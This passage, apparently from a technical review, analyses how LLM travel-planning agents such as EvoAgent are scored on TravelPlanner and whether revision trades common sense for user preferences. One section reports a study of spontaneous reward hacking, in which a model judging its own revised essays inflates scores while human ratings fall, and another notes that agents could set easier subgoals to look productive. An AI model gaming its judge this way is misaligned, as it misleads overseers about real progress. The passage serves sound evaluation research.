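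Running both settings on the same requests gives a more sensitive comparison. Suppose 90 of 180 plans pass every commonsense rule before a change and 78 pass after it. With two separate sets of requests, this drop could easily be due to chance. With the same requests, the evaluator can count how many results changed in each direction and apply McNemar's test, which ignores requests whose result stayed the same. If 15 requests went from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. If 45 went from pass to fail and 33 from fail to pass, the net loss is still 12, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a fifth of the time.

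Even a paired test has limited power on a benchmark of this size. If one request in five changes its result, the 95% interval for the difference in macro rates is about ±6.5 points on TravelPlanner's 180 validation tasks and ±2.8 points on its 1,000 test tasks. The test could miss a trade-off of two or three points on either set, even though that would be large enough to annoy users of a popular service.

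### Averages and combined scores

Newer benchmarks often combine preferences and common sense in one number. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, test agents on shopping and on detailed travel itineraries. They give each travel plan four scores:

- The *commonsense score* covers eight dimensions, such as opening hours and route consistency, with 21 individual checks between them. A plan earns one eighth for each dimension in which it passes every check.
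- The *personalized score* is 1 if the plan satisfies all of the user's stated requirements and 0 otherwise.
- The *composite score* is the average of the commonsense and personalized scores.
- *Case accuracy* is 1 if both of those scores are perfect and 0 otherwise.

The composite weights the commonsense and personalized scores equally, but it gives partial credit only for commonsense. A plan loses 6.25 points out of 100 for each commonsense dimension it breaks, and it loses 50 if it misses even one stated requirement. An agent could satisfy its last missing requirement, break seven of the eight commonsense dimensions in the process, and still gain 6.25 points. For the same reason, a ten-point rise in the average personalized score doesn't represent the same improvement as a ten-point rise in the commonsense score.

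Some of the published results show how much the composite can conceal:

| Model | Commonsense | Personalized | Composite | Case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, without thinking | 37.3 | 13.0 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Plus, with thinking | 35.4 | 22.4 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Seed-1.8-high | 43.6 | 56.7 | 50.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.3 | 42.0 | 52.2 | 3.2 |

"Thinking" here means that the model reasons at length before it acts. It made Qwen-Plus better at satisfying users and slightly worse at common sense, and raised the composite by nearly four points. Case accuracy was zero with and without thinking. The last two models are about two points apart on the composite, but one is much better at stated requirements and the other at common sense. That difference matters to a developer choosing between them, because a program can more easily catch a restaurant that is closed on Mondays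 than identify which of the user's wishes the agent ignored.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, each with little or no reasoning and again with the maximum amount. On average, reasoning raised the commonsense score by 12.9 points and the personalized score by 21.5. These averages completely hide the result for Qwen-Plus, the only model whose scores moved in opposite directions. Its personalized score rose while its commonsense score fell by 1.9 points. That fall may be noise, even though the researchers ran each task four times. An average over nine models would hide a much larger fall in one of them almost as well, which matters because a developer usually deploys only one model.

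*TripScore* (2025) also merges its detailed criteria into a single score, which doubles as the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its outputs receive. This method needs a single number as its reward, and it generally produced higher-scoring itineraries than prompting or supervised training. A higher reward is good evidence that the itineraries improved by the benchmark's own standard, but it can't show whether common sense and preferences both improved, so the evaluator has to report the components as well.

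A minimum score for each component limits how low that component can fall while the combined score stays high. Nimasha and colleagues' planner accepts a draft only if its weighted total is at least 75 out of 100 and each of its five components scores at least 60. A component could still drop from 100 to 60 without causing a rejection.

Plotting the two scores against each other avoids the need for weights. The commonsense score goes on the horizontal axis and the preference score on the vertical one. Each point is one setting of an agent, and a line joins the settings of the same model. If the line runs up and to the right, both scores improved. If it runs up and to the left, as it would for Qwen-Plus, the preference score rose while the commonsense score fell, which is a possible trade-off.

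### A protocol for testing a trade-off

The following steps apply to any change to an agent, including the extra iterations and larger populations in EvoAgent.

1. **Decide what to measure before running anything.** List the rules on each side, choose micro or macro rates, and set the smallest fall in the commonsense score that would matter to users.
2. **Run both settings on the same requests.** Keep the model, the tools and the rest of the prompt the same, and run each setting several times. Keep the parser the same too. Xie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use a language model to convert each itinerary into a structured form before scoring it, and a change in how the agent writes its plans could cause more parsing errors.
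3. **Separate delivery from quality.** Report the delivery rate for each setting. Then pair the runs request by request, and calculate both scores on the pairs in which both settings delivered a plan.
4. **Score the preferences again on feasible plans.** Use the pairs in which both plans pass the feasibility rules, and report how many pairs remain. On TravelPlanner, both plans must also pass Within Sandbox and Complete Information, because the script gives no credit for hard constraints otherwise.
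5. **Calculate an interval for each change.** Average the runs for each request, then use a bootstrap over requests to get a 95% interval for the change in each score.
6. **Look at single rules and single models.** Find out which rules account for any fall. Check also whether the requests that gained a preference are the ones that lost a rule. If they are different requests, the agent probably isn't giving up one thing to get the other.
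7. **Apply a fixed standard.** Call the result a trade-off if the interval for one score is entirely above zero and the interval for the other entirely below it. If the preference score is the one that rose, the gain should also appear among the feasible plans in step 4. When an interval includes zero, the test has not settled the question for that score, and the remedy is more requests or more runs.

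## Testing the effect of more iterations and more generated agents

The shift Yuan and colleagues reported comes from testing four settings of EvoAgent on two models. Their published scores are enough to separate the results by model and estimate the noise, but a full paired comparison would need the individual plans.

### How EvoAgent revises a plan

An evolutionary algorithm improves a set of candidate solutions by varying them and keeping the better ones. EvoAgent applies this idea to agents. It starts with an existing agent, called the *initial agent*, and that agent's first plan. Yuan and colleagues ran it on TravelPlanner in sole-planning mode, so the agent did no searching. Each iteration has four steps:

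1. Crossover: a language model looks at the current results, decides which skills need improvement and updates the descriptions of the existing agents.
2. Mutation: the model describes new agents that differ from the earlier ones.
3. Quality check: the model reads each new description and retains or discards the agent.
4. Result update: each retained agent writes its own plan, and the model merges these plans with the one from the previous iteration.

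In the Myrtle Beach example, the model proposed a hotel agent when it already had an accommodation agent, and the quality check removed the duplicate.

Yuan and colleagues write each setting as EvoAgent(*N*,*T*), where *N* is the population size and *T* is the number of iterations. The method adds *N* × *T* agents per request, so EvoAgent(1,3) adds three agents and EvoAgent(3,3) adds nine.

The prompts are simpler than the four steps suggest, since a single prompt covers both crossover and mutation. It contains the request, the current plan, the descriptions of earlier experts, and an instruction to describe one new expert who will handle one sub-task. In the quality check, the model judges whether the new expert duplicates an earlier one and whether it can help answer the user's question. In the update, the model receives its old plan, the expert's plan and a warning that the expert may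 be wrong, and revises its own plan "to better answer the question".

None of these steps checks the plan against TravelPlanner's rules. When each iteration generates only one new agent, there is also no alternative to the merged plan, so a revision that makes the plan worse still goes into the next iteration.

When *N* is above one, EvoAgent has several new plans to combine. Yuan and colleagues tried three strategies: picking one plan at random ("Random"), having a model choose the best one ("PK"), and giving the model all of them ("All-in"). The All-in prompt leaves out the warning that an expert may be wrong, so moving from one agent to several under this strategy changes the instructions as well as the number of agents.

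### Average scores

Yuan and colleagues varied *N* and *T* in an ablation study, which changes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They used TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests with GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro, and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the models' output, to zero. The table shows the average micro pass rates with the quality check switched on.

| Setting | New agents | Commonsense (%) | Hard constraints (%) |
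|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planner, no EvoAgent | 0 | 59.5 | 13.7 |
| *N* = 1, *T* = 3 | 3 | 68.9 | 14.0 |
| *N* = 1, *T* = 5 | 5 | 67.5 | 16.9 |
| *N* = 2, *T* = 3 | 6 | 67.0 | 15.2 |
| *N* = 3, *T* = 3 | 9 | 66.8 | 15.8 |

Each larger setting scores lower than EvoAgent(1,3) on commonsense and higher on hard constraints, which is the basis for the claimed trade-off. The changes are small, with commonsense falling by 1.4 to 2.1 points and hard constraints rising by 1.2 to 2.9. All the larger settings still score well above the plain planner on commonsense.

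The effect of population size depends on whether the quality check is used. Without it, the method scored 62.8% on commonsense and 12.7% on hard constraints with two agents per iteration, and 62.7% and 13.7% with three. In each case, both scores were lower than with one agent.

Undelivered plans explain part of that decline. With the All-in strategy, three agents and no quality check, GPT-3.5 delivered only 93.3% of its plans. Yuan and colleagues found that unsuitable agents sometimes wrote plans too long to fit into the model's input. In one case, the model created a nutritionist agent that filled the itinerary with nutritional breakdowns.

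### Separate results for each model

The averages combine results from two models that behaved differently. The rows for two and three agents in the table below are averages over the three selection strategies.

| Setting | GPT-3.5, commonsense | GPT-3.5, hard | Gemini-Pro, commonsense | Gemini-Pro, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* = 1, *T* = 3 | 64.2 | 11.0 | 73.5 | 16.9 |
| *N* = 1, *T* = 5 | 61.0 | 12.6 | 74.0 | 21.2 |
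| *N* = 2, *T* = 3 | 65.2 | 13.7 | 68.7 | 16.7 |
| *N* = 3, *T* = 3 | 64.1 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 18.5 |

With two more iterations, GPT-3.5 lost 3.2 points on commonsense and gained 1.6 on hard constraints. Gemini-Pro improved on both, so the average decline in commonsense comes entirely from GPT-3.5.

With more agents, the decline comes from Gemini-Pro instead, whose commonsense score fell by four to five points while GPT-3.5's barely changed. At *N* = 2, neither model showed a trade-off between common sense and hard constraints. The average appears to show one because it combines GPT-3.5's gain on hard constraints with Gemini-Pro's loss on common sense. At *N* = 3, Gemini-Pro showed a possible trade-off, losing 4.0 points on common sense and gaining 1.6 on hard constraints.

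The results also vary with the selection strategy. Two models, three strategies and two population sizes give twelve combinations to compare with EvoAgent(1,3). The commonsense score fell and the hard-constraint score rose in five of them, four of which used Gemini-Pro. Both scores fell in two others. In the remaining five, the hard-constraint score rose and the commonsense score rose or stayed the same.

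The macro pass rates give more support to the original claim. Yuan and colleagues included them for the five-iteration runs in a version of their paper from July 2024. Converted to numbers of plans out of 180, they are:

| Plans that pass | GPT-3.5, *T* = 3 | GPT-3.5, *T* = 5 | Gemini-Pro, *T* = 3 | Gemini-Pro, *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All commonsense rules | 14 | 9 | 23 | 16 |
| All hard constraints | 8 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
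| Everything | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

By this measure, there was a trade-off for both models. Gemini-Pro's plans had slightly fewer commonsense violations in total after five iterations, but these were spread over more plans, so fewer plans were perfect.

The 2025 conference version leaves out these macro rates. It still cites its main results table as support for the claim, although that table now has only the three-iteration runs.

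### How much of the change could be noise

GPT-3.5's drop of 3.2 points is about 46 extra violations in 1,440 commonsense checks, or one for every four plans. To judge whether chance could produce this, suppose that checks in the same plan have a correlation of 0.2. The 95% interval for the difference between the two settings then depends on how similar the results for each request are:

- about ±5.5 points if a request's scores in the two settings are unrelated
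- about ±3.9 points if they have a correlation of 0.5
- about ±2.4 points if they have a correlation of 0.8

GPT-3.5's drop is outside the interval only in the last case. A correlation that high is possible, because a five-iteration run may start with the same three iterations as the three-iteration run. The average drop for the two models is 1.4 points, which is within the narrower interval for the average in all three cases.

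The evidence on preferences is weaker. The 180 requests contain 420 hard constraints. GPT-3.5 went from satisfying 46 of them to 53, and Gemini-Pro went from 71 to 89. Gemini-Pro's gain is 4.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points, assuming moderate correlations of 0.2 within plans and 0.5 between settings.

GPT-3.5's fall in macro rate, from 14 plans to 9, would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if no plan had improved from failing to passing. Gemini-Pro's fall from 23 to 16 would be significant only if at most one plan had improved. If the two models' plans are pooled and treated as independent, the fall from 37 to 25 would be significant with up to nine improvements. The macro result is therefore suggestive, but determining whether it is significant would require the results for individual plans.

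The decline in Gemini-Pro's commonsense score with more agents is harder to attribute to chance. All six combinations with extra agents scored between 3.4 and 6.2 points below the single-agent run. All six are compared with that same run, but the five-iteration run, which also used one agent at a time, scored about the same.

These intervals do not cover differences between research groups' runs. Xie and colleagues reported a commonsense score of 60.2% for GPT-3.5 as a plain planner, while Yuan and colleagues reported 57.3% on the same 180 requests. For Gemini-Pro on hard constraints, the two groups reported 9.3% and 16.4%. They may have used different versions of the models, but the 7.1-point gap is larger than any gain on hard constraints that Yuan and colleagues got by adding iterations or agents to EvoAgent(1,3).

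### Results that contradict the simple story

The first three iterations of revision mostly improved how well plans followed commonsense rules, not user preferences. With GPT-3.5, EvoAgent(1,3) raised the plain planner's commonsense score from 57.3% to 64.2% and left its hard-constraint score at 11.0%. With Gemini-Pro, commonsense rose from 61.7% to 73.5% and hard constraints from 16.4% to 16.9%. However, the plain planner had delivered only 90% of its plans with Gemini-Pro, and among delivered plans, commonsense rose from about 68.6% to 73.5% while hard constraints fell from about 18.2% to 16.9%.

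GPT-4 improved on both kinds of requirement. Its commonsense score rose from 79.4% to 81.5%, its hard-constraint score rose from 27.5% to 31.4%, and the number of plans that met every requirement rose from 4 to 13. Yuan and colleagues report only the three-iteration setting for GPT-4, so its commonsense score might still have fallen with more iterations.

The scores of Mistral-7B, the weakest model, did change in the direction claimed. Its commonsense score fell from 64.7% to 60.1%, while its hard-constraint score rose from 3.1% to 4.5%, or six more constraints met.

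Yuan and colleagues also tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, here three times and without new agents. GPT-4's hard-constraint score dropped from 27.5% to 12.4%, and its commonsense score from 79.4% to 75.3%. GPT-3.5's hard-constraint score dropped from 11.0% to 3.1%, and its commonsense score from 57.3% to 56.0%. So a general tendency of models to favour preferences when they revise does not explain the shift in EvoAgent.

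In another variant, called Suggest, the new agents give advice and the initial agent rewrites the plan. The average commonsense score rose from 59.5% to 61.7%, but the hard-constraint score fell from 13.7% to 8.4%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that suggestions can help with common sense but greatly harm the plan's fit with user preferences.

Suggest seems to have made both models' plans worse at meeting user preferences without making them better at common sense. GPT-3.5's commonsense score rose by only 0.2 points. Gemini-Pro's rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, but its delivery rate also rose, from 90% to 100%. Among delivered plans, its commonsense score fell from about 68.6% to 65.8%.

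### The proposed bias and the wording of the prompts

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the shift occurs because the initial agent is biased toward prioritizing user preferences over commonsense rules when it adjusts its plan in response to the new agents' results. They did not test this hypothesis and leave it to future work. The July 2024 version does not contain the hypothesis, and its claim about the shift covers population size but not iterations.

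The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with some of their results. The initial agent also handled the updates in the first three iterations, when most of the improvement was in common sense. In the Suggest variant it did all the rewriting, and the plans lost preferences. A bias that appears only after the third iteration, or only when there are several new agents, needs further explanation.

It is also unclear what the bias would consist of. The initial agent is a language model with a prompt, and the same model merges the plans. A bias could come from the model's training, from telling the model that the old plan is its own, or from the wording of the update prompt.

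The wording of the prompts is a plausible cause. In every update, the model has to produce a better answer to the question, which contains the user's budget, room type and other preferences in detail. For the PK strategy, the model selects the result that can best "meet the query", and the All-in prompt uses similar words. None of these prompts mentions commonsense rules.

The model may still see some of the rules, because the "question" in these prompts probably includes TravelPlanner's whole task prompt. Yuan and colleagues use the same placeholder for the plain planner, which needs the flight and restaurant data to plan a trip. In the task prompt, Xie and colleagues tell the model to use the data provided and follow common sense, and they explain how to write the current city on days when the traveller moves. But they do not mention minimum stays or tell the model to avoid repeating restaurants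 and attractions.

The sample plan in the same prompt breaks a requirement of each kind. It has breakfast at the Olive Tree Cafe on the second day and lunch there on the third, which violates the Diverse Restaurants rule. It also includes two flights, although the sample request rules them out. Xie and colleagues provide the plan to show the format, but a model may also imitate its mistakes.

The expert descriptions also tend to repeat what the user asked for, at least in one published example. For a trip from Buffalo to Atlanta with a budget of $1,100, GPT-4 created experts on food, transport and local attractions. All three descriptions mention the budget, and none mentions minimum stays or repeated restaurants. (Two of them do mention the distance between places, and one mentions opening hours. These are matters of common sense too, but TravelPlanner doesn't check them.)

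Wording alone doesn't explain the early gains in common sense, since the first three iterations presumably used the same prompts. The early experts may fill gaps, such as a missing dinner or flight, which helps with the Complete Information rule. Once the plan is complete, later experts can only replace items, and a replacement that suits the request better may break a rule that the old item satisfied. The prompt also forbids repeating an earlier expert, so after experts on food, transport and sights, the fourth and fifth may have less to contribute. Results for each commonsense rule after each iteration would show whether this happened.

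Part of the gain in hard constraints could also come from the scoring script, which gives a plan no credit for hard constraints if it has invented or missing items. An extra iteration that replaced invented restaurants with real ones would therefore raise the hard-constraint score too.

Nimasha and colleagues' budget loop lowered the commonsense micro rate, which gives some support to the idea that the target of a revision matters. Their experiment used a different method and model, so it shows only that such an effect can occur.

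### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct test is to present the model with conflicts and see what it keeps. For the Myrtle Beach trip, an experimenter could write two plans that differ only in the room:

- Room A accepts pets but requires a stay of five nights.
- Room B does not accept pets but allows a stay of two nights.

In half the trials, the model's existing plan has room A and the expert's plan has room B. In the other half, the rooms are swapped. A model that chooses based on preferences will tend to choose room A in both cases, while a model that chooses based on whose plan it is, its own or the expert's, will change its choice when the rooms are swapped. The experimenter would need many pairs of trials, covering different rules and preferences, and should leave out any third room that would satisfy both the rule and the preference.

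Repeating the trials with different instructions would show how much the wording contributes to the preference for room A. The trials would compare the original instruction to answer the question better, a neutral instruction to merge the two plans, and an instruction to satisfy both the request and a list of commonsense rules. If the preference disappears with the neutral instruction, the original wording is the likely cause. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be in the model or in its role as author of the old plan. Removing the labels that show whose plan each one is would distinguish between those two causes.

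These trials would show how the model resolves a conflict, but not how often conflicts arise in real runs. For that, the experimenter needs to run EvoAgent itself in several versions, with the same requests and model:

| Version | What changes | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | No shift over repeated runs would suggest that the published one was noise |
| Unlabelled plans | The model does not know which plan is its own | A smaller shift would point to the initial agent's role |
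| Balanced instruction | The update prompt gives commonsense rules and preferences equal weight | A smaller shift would point to the wording, though an explicit list could also compensate for a bias in the model |
| No experts | The model rewrites its plan without seeing a new one | The same shift would mean that new agents are not the cause |

Each run should continue for at least five iterations, and the experimenter should save and score the plan after each one. This would show when commonsense scores start to fall and which rules account for the drop. The experimenter should also measure the shift among plans with no invented or missing items, to rule out an effect of the scoring script.

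Tests of population size should use the same prompt and selection strategy for one new agent as for three. Yuan and colleagues' code has settings for the number of iterations, the population size and the selection strategy. It also has separate options for the main-results method and the ablation method, so a rerun should use the ablation option throughout.

### Results with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of iterations and population sizes on a newer model. Choi and colleagues ran EvoAgent with agents that did their own searching, and reported these results on the validation set:

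| Model | Commonsense micro (%) | Hard micro (%) | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.1 | 57.9 | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.1 | 38.1 | 8.0 |

The hard-constraint scores are much higher than those of GPT-3.5 and the original Gemini-Pro, but the commonsense scores are only somewhat higher. Because the models changed and there is only one EvoAgent setting for each, this doesn't show that EvoAgent favours preferences on newer models. Jeong and colleagues also list EvoAgent with Gemini-2.5-Pro as a baseline, but they took the scores from earlier work, so their table is not a second replication.

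Other methods show that many rounds of revision need not make plans break more commonsense rules. The planner in *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) checks its drafts with constraint evaluation functions, and its final pass rate levelled off at its maximum as the number of iterations increased. Lee and colleagues' evolutionary search, which also generates, combines and refines plans over many rounds, satisfied both kinds of requirement on 95.6% of TravelPlanner tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Unlike EvoAgent, both methods use an evaluator to give the model feedback on what is wrong with a draft.

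A multi-agent system can also score high on both types of constraint. *IMAGINE* (2025) reports that one such system scored 93.7% on commonsense constraints and 77.7% on hard constraints on the 1,000 test tasks. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step on its own, scored 84.2% and 49.9%. The two systems differ in more than the number of agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents.

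## Testing the effect of feedback and of specialist agents

EvoAgent combines revision with new agents, so its results can't show which of the two changed the scores. Other researchers have tested feedback and division of labour separately, most of them on TravelPlanner.

### Four rounds of feedback on commonsense rules

Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a plan for each of the 180 validation requests and GPT-4-Turbo revise it over four rounds. Both models are now several generations old, so the scores are history. The design is still useful, because only the source of the feedback varied:

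- TravelPlanner's own rules, run as a program
- GPT-4-Turbo
- GPT-3.5-Turbo
- random content in the format of real feedback

All the feedback concerned commonsense rules. TravelPlanner comments on hard constraints only when a plan has passed every commonsense rule, and Chen and colleagues kept to that order. The agents delivered a plan for every request, so missing plans don't distort the results after four rounds:

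| Feedback (%) | Commonsense micro | Commonsense macro | Hard micro | Hard macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 82.6 | 32.2 | 41.2 | 17.8 | 7.2 |
| Rules | 89.1 | 59.4 | 49.8 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.4 | 28.3 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.4 | 26.7 | 40.7 | 18.9 | 7.8 |
| Random | 82.6 | 30.6 | 44.8 | 18.3 | 7.2 |

Feedback from the rules raised every score, including the hard-constraint scores, although none of it mentioned budgets or cuisines. This is partly because the scoring script links the two scores, and probably also partly because of the reviser. With random feedback, the hard micro rate rose to 47.1% after one round and was still 44.8% after four. Random comments contain no information about the plan, so either this was chance or GPT-4-Turbo improved a weaker model's work just by rewriting it. The gain from the rules was 8.6 points,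 5.0 more than the gain from random feedback.

Most of the benefit came in the first round, when feedback from the rules improved 46.1% of the plans and made 1.1% worse. In the second round, it improved 8.9% and made 14.4% worse. Between the first round and the fourth, commonsense violations rose from 148 to 157, but faulty plans fell from 88 to 73. The macro rate therefore kept rising after the micro rate had levelled off.

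With GPT-4-Turbo's feedback, plans did better on commonsense rules and worse on user preferences by the micro rates, but the reverse by the macro rates. Commonsense violations fell from 251 to 196, but the number of plans without any also fell, from 58 to 51. Chen and colleagues explain that the models sometimes flagged errors in correct plans, and the reviser then introduced real ones. In the first round, GPT-4-Turbo's feedback made 25% of the plans worse, the same share as random feedback. It was better than random feedback only because it improved more plans, 34.4% against 21.7%.

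### Whether the shift follows the subject of the feedback

A model might attend to whatever the feedback mentions and neglect everything else. If so, feedback on commonsense rules should lead it to satisfy fewer user preferences, and vice versa. Nimasha and colleagues' budget loop, which lowered the commonsense micro rate, fits this idea. So do the micro rates for GPT-4-Turbo's feedback, but the evidence is weak. The hard micro rate fell from 41.2% to 37.9%, a difference of 14 constraints out of 420. That is within the margin of error, which is about 5.5 points under the same correlation assumptions as for EvoAgent (0.2 within plans and 0.5 between settings).

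The comparison with random feedback is more informative because it removes the effect of having a stronger model rewrite the plan. In each of the four rounds, the commonsense micro rate was 2.0 to 4.6 points higher with GPT-4-Turbo's feedback than with random feedback, but the hard micro rate was 5.0 to 8.3 points lower.

However, GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback left the hard micro rate about four to six points below the random control while hardly changing common sense, so plans can lose preferences without gaining common sense. Feedback from the rules covered the same subject as feedback from the two models, but without any such loss. Accuracy therefore seems to matter at least as much as subject. An accurate comment identifies the faulty item, so the reviser can leave the rest alone, whereas a mistaken comment may cause it to replace a hotel that the user would have been happy with. Random feedback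 doesn't fit this account well, since it was mistaken too, unless the reviser ignored most of it as implausible.

A cleaner test would vary the subject of the feedback and its source independently. The same model would revise the same drafts with feedback on commonsense rules, on hard constraints or on both, once from a program and once from a model. In a control condition, it would be told to revise but get no feedback. If the subject determines the direction in which scores change, the two scores should move in opposite directions in the two conditions with feedback on only one subject, whether that feedback comes from a program or a model.

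### Drift over repeated revisions

Without a program that checks the rules, a developer may ask a model to judge whether a revision is an improvement. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to such judgements over several rounds. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had one model play both author and judge. The judge scored the essay and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. This cycle ran five times. People with a background in the humanities then scored every version with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts or the judge's comments.

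With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. When the same model scored each essay on its own, with no record of the editing, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap wasn't simply due to poor judgment of essays. The gap was largest when the author and judge both saw the last three drafts, and it became statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and human scores for its later essays were rising.

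Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where the judge's scores and the human scores both kept improving. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell, while the judge's scores kept rising.

The essay experiment shows that a judge that shares the author's history can report progress where readers see none. It doesn't show that revision favours preferences, because essays have no commonsense rules in TravelPlanner's sense. A developer of a planning agent should at least have the judge read the request and the latest plan without that history, and compare its verdicts with an independent score at each round.

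*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model as a judge, keeping a revision only if the judge prefers it to the previous answer and otherwise stopping. GPT-4 preferred the results to those of revision without a judge 74% of the time, but GPT-4 is also a model and could miss some of the same errors as the judge. A similar judge might have saved many of the plans that Chen and colleagues' reviser made worse, but only if it could recognise a broken plan.

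Sometimes a revised plan looks worse by one standard but works better. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. An agent wrote a list of subgoals and tried to carry them out, and if it got stuck it could revise the list once. They compared the lists with plans based on experts' annotations. For the model GPT-5-nano, the table shows the share of human steps that had an exact counterpart in the agent's plan and the share that had none:

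| Form of the plan | Exact match, before → after | Missing, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 60.6% → 56.1% | 4.2% → 4.0% |
| PDDL | 67.7% → 59.0% | 2.2% → 14.5% |

The revised plans matched the human ones less closely, yet the agent completed more of its subgoals and more of the tasks. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that exploring the site first leads to plans the agent can carry out. The number of completed subgoals is weak evidence on its own, because an agent could raise it by setting easier subgoals. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence, although a model judged task completion too. For travel plans, this result is a reason to score the requirements directly rather than the resemblance to a reference itinerary, since a plan with a different hotel may satisfy all the same rules.

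### A notebook, an orchestrator and missing plans

Specialist agents are meant to help by giving each agent less to handle. Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, built a team of specialists for the version of TravelPlanner in which agents search for information themselves. Separate specialists handle transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and a compiler agent writes the itinerary.

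In the simplest version, the compiler receives only the team's conversation, so it can use only what the specialists included there. Ou and colleagues added a notebook that gives the compiler all the specialists' search results. With GPT-4o, the notebook raised the commonsense micro rate from 67.8% to 71.4% and the hard micro rate from 12.9% to 39.8%.

The scoring script probably contributed to the second gain, since the notebook reduced the number of invented names and flight numbers. But only 17.5% of the plans contained an invented item before the change, so fixing those plans could explain a 27-point rise only if their requests had unusually many constraints. The notebook also gives the compiler the price and house rules of every room the hotel agent found, which the compiler needs to keep to a budget or find a room that accepts pets.

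The next change replaced the fixed order, in which each specialist contributes once, with an orchestrator. This model chooses which specialist goes next and can call one back. Ou and colleagues give the example of a trip where the only restaurant with vegetarian food takes the total over budget. A cheaper flight may solve the problem, but in a fixed order the transport agent has already finished.

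With Claude Sonnet 4, the orchestrator lowered the commonsense micro rate from 77.0% to 73.8% and raised the hard micro rate from 63.4% to 69.9%. This looks like the trade-off that Yuan and colleagues described. However, the delivery rate also fell, from 96.25% to 87.5%, because some conversations reached the step limit before the team produced a plan.

The percentages fit a test of 80 requests, which have 640 commonsense checks between them. The fixed order delivered 77 plans and the orchestrator 70:

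```
                     fixed order           orchestrator
all requests         493 / 640 = 77.0%     472 / 640 = 73.8%
delivered plans      493 / 616 = 80.0%     472 / 560 = 84.3%
```

The published figures confirm that undelivered plans count as failures here, because the reported 77.03% equals 493 out of 640, and no whole number out of 616 gives that percentage. Delivering seven fewer plans removed about 45 passes, and better plans added back 24.

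The corrected hard micro rate is less certain, because the undelivered requests could each have had one to four constraints. It is between 64.5% and 67.8% for the fixed order and between 73.9% and 89.0% for the orchestrator. The orchestrator's rate is therefore higher whichever requests were missing, so the trade-off disappears.

The orchestrator's plans might look better only because it failed on the difficult requests. Suppose it failed on the same three requests as the fixed order, plus seven others. To explain the whole improvement, those seven would have to account for 35 of the fixed order's 123 commonsense violations. That is five per plan, when the average faulty plan had 2.4, which is possible but would be a strange coincidence.

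The same correction changes several of the other comparisons. The last column is approximate, for the reason given above.

| Model and setting | Plans delivered | Commonsense, reported (%) | Commonsense, delivered (%) | Hard, reported (%) | Hard, delivered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single agent | 73 | 67.5 | 74.0 | 34.4 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, fixed order | 77 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 63.4 | 66 |
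| Claude Sonnet 4, orchestrator | 70 | 73.8 | 84.3 | 69.9 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, single agent | 73 | 68.6 | 75.2 | 18.3 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, fixed order | 77 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 39.8 | 41 |
| GPT-4o, orchestrator | 67 | 65.0 | 77.6 | 24.7 | 30 |

When GPT-4o moved from a single agent to the orchestrated team, both scores again improved among delivered plans, although the reported scores also suggest a trade-off. Looking only at delivered plans can also reveal a trade-off. When GPT-4o switched from the fixed order to the orchestrator, both reported scores fell. Among delivered plans, the common-sense score rose by about three points and the hard-constraint score fell by about twelve, so any trade-off here went against the user's preferences.

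With only 80 requests, the margin of error is about 5 points for changes in the commonsense rate and 8 points for changes in the hard-constraint rate. The orchestrator's effect on the commonsense rate could be due to chance for either model. Its effect on the hard-constraint rate is less likely to be, and it went in opposite directions for the two models.

The corrected scores measure the quality of the plans but not the value of the system, since the system doesn't help a user who gets no plan. With the orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4's final pass rate over all requests rose from 15% to 25%, so the gain in quality more than made up for the missing plans.

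### Rules that need an owner

Every agent in Ou and colleagues' team can read the request, including the budget, but no specialist's prompt mentions the budget. The restaurant agent's prompt asks for different restaurants, and the hotel agent's asks it to check each hotel's requirements. Each specialist can make a sensible choice and the total can still be too high. The compiler then has to notice the problem, and someone has to decide which specialist's choice to change.

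The way the developer divides the work determines which rules cause this difficulty. Bui and colleagues' system, HiMAP-Travel, has one planner for each day instead of one for each speciality. A *coordinator* chooses the cities and gives each planner its task. A *monitor*, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, records what the planners have booked and spent. The two systems divide responsibilities as follows.

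| Rule | Divided by speciality | Divided by day |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | No specialist | Monitor |
| Diverse Restaurants | Restaurant agent | Monitor |
| Reasonable City Route | Transport agent | Coordinator |
| Minimum Nights Stay | Hotel agent, using dates set by the transport agent | Each day's planner separately |

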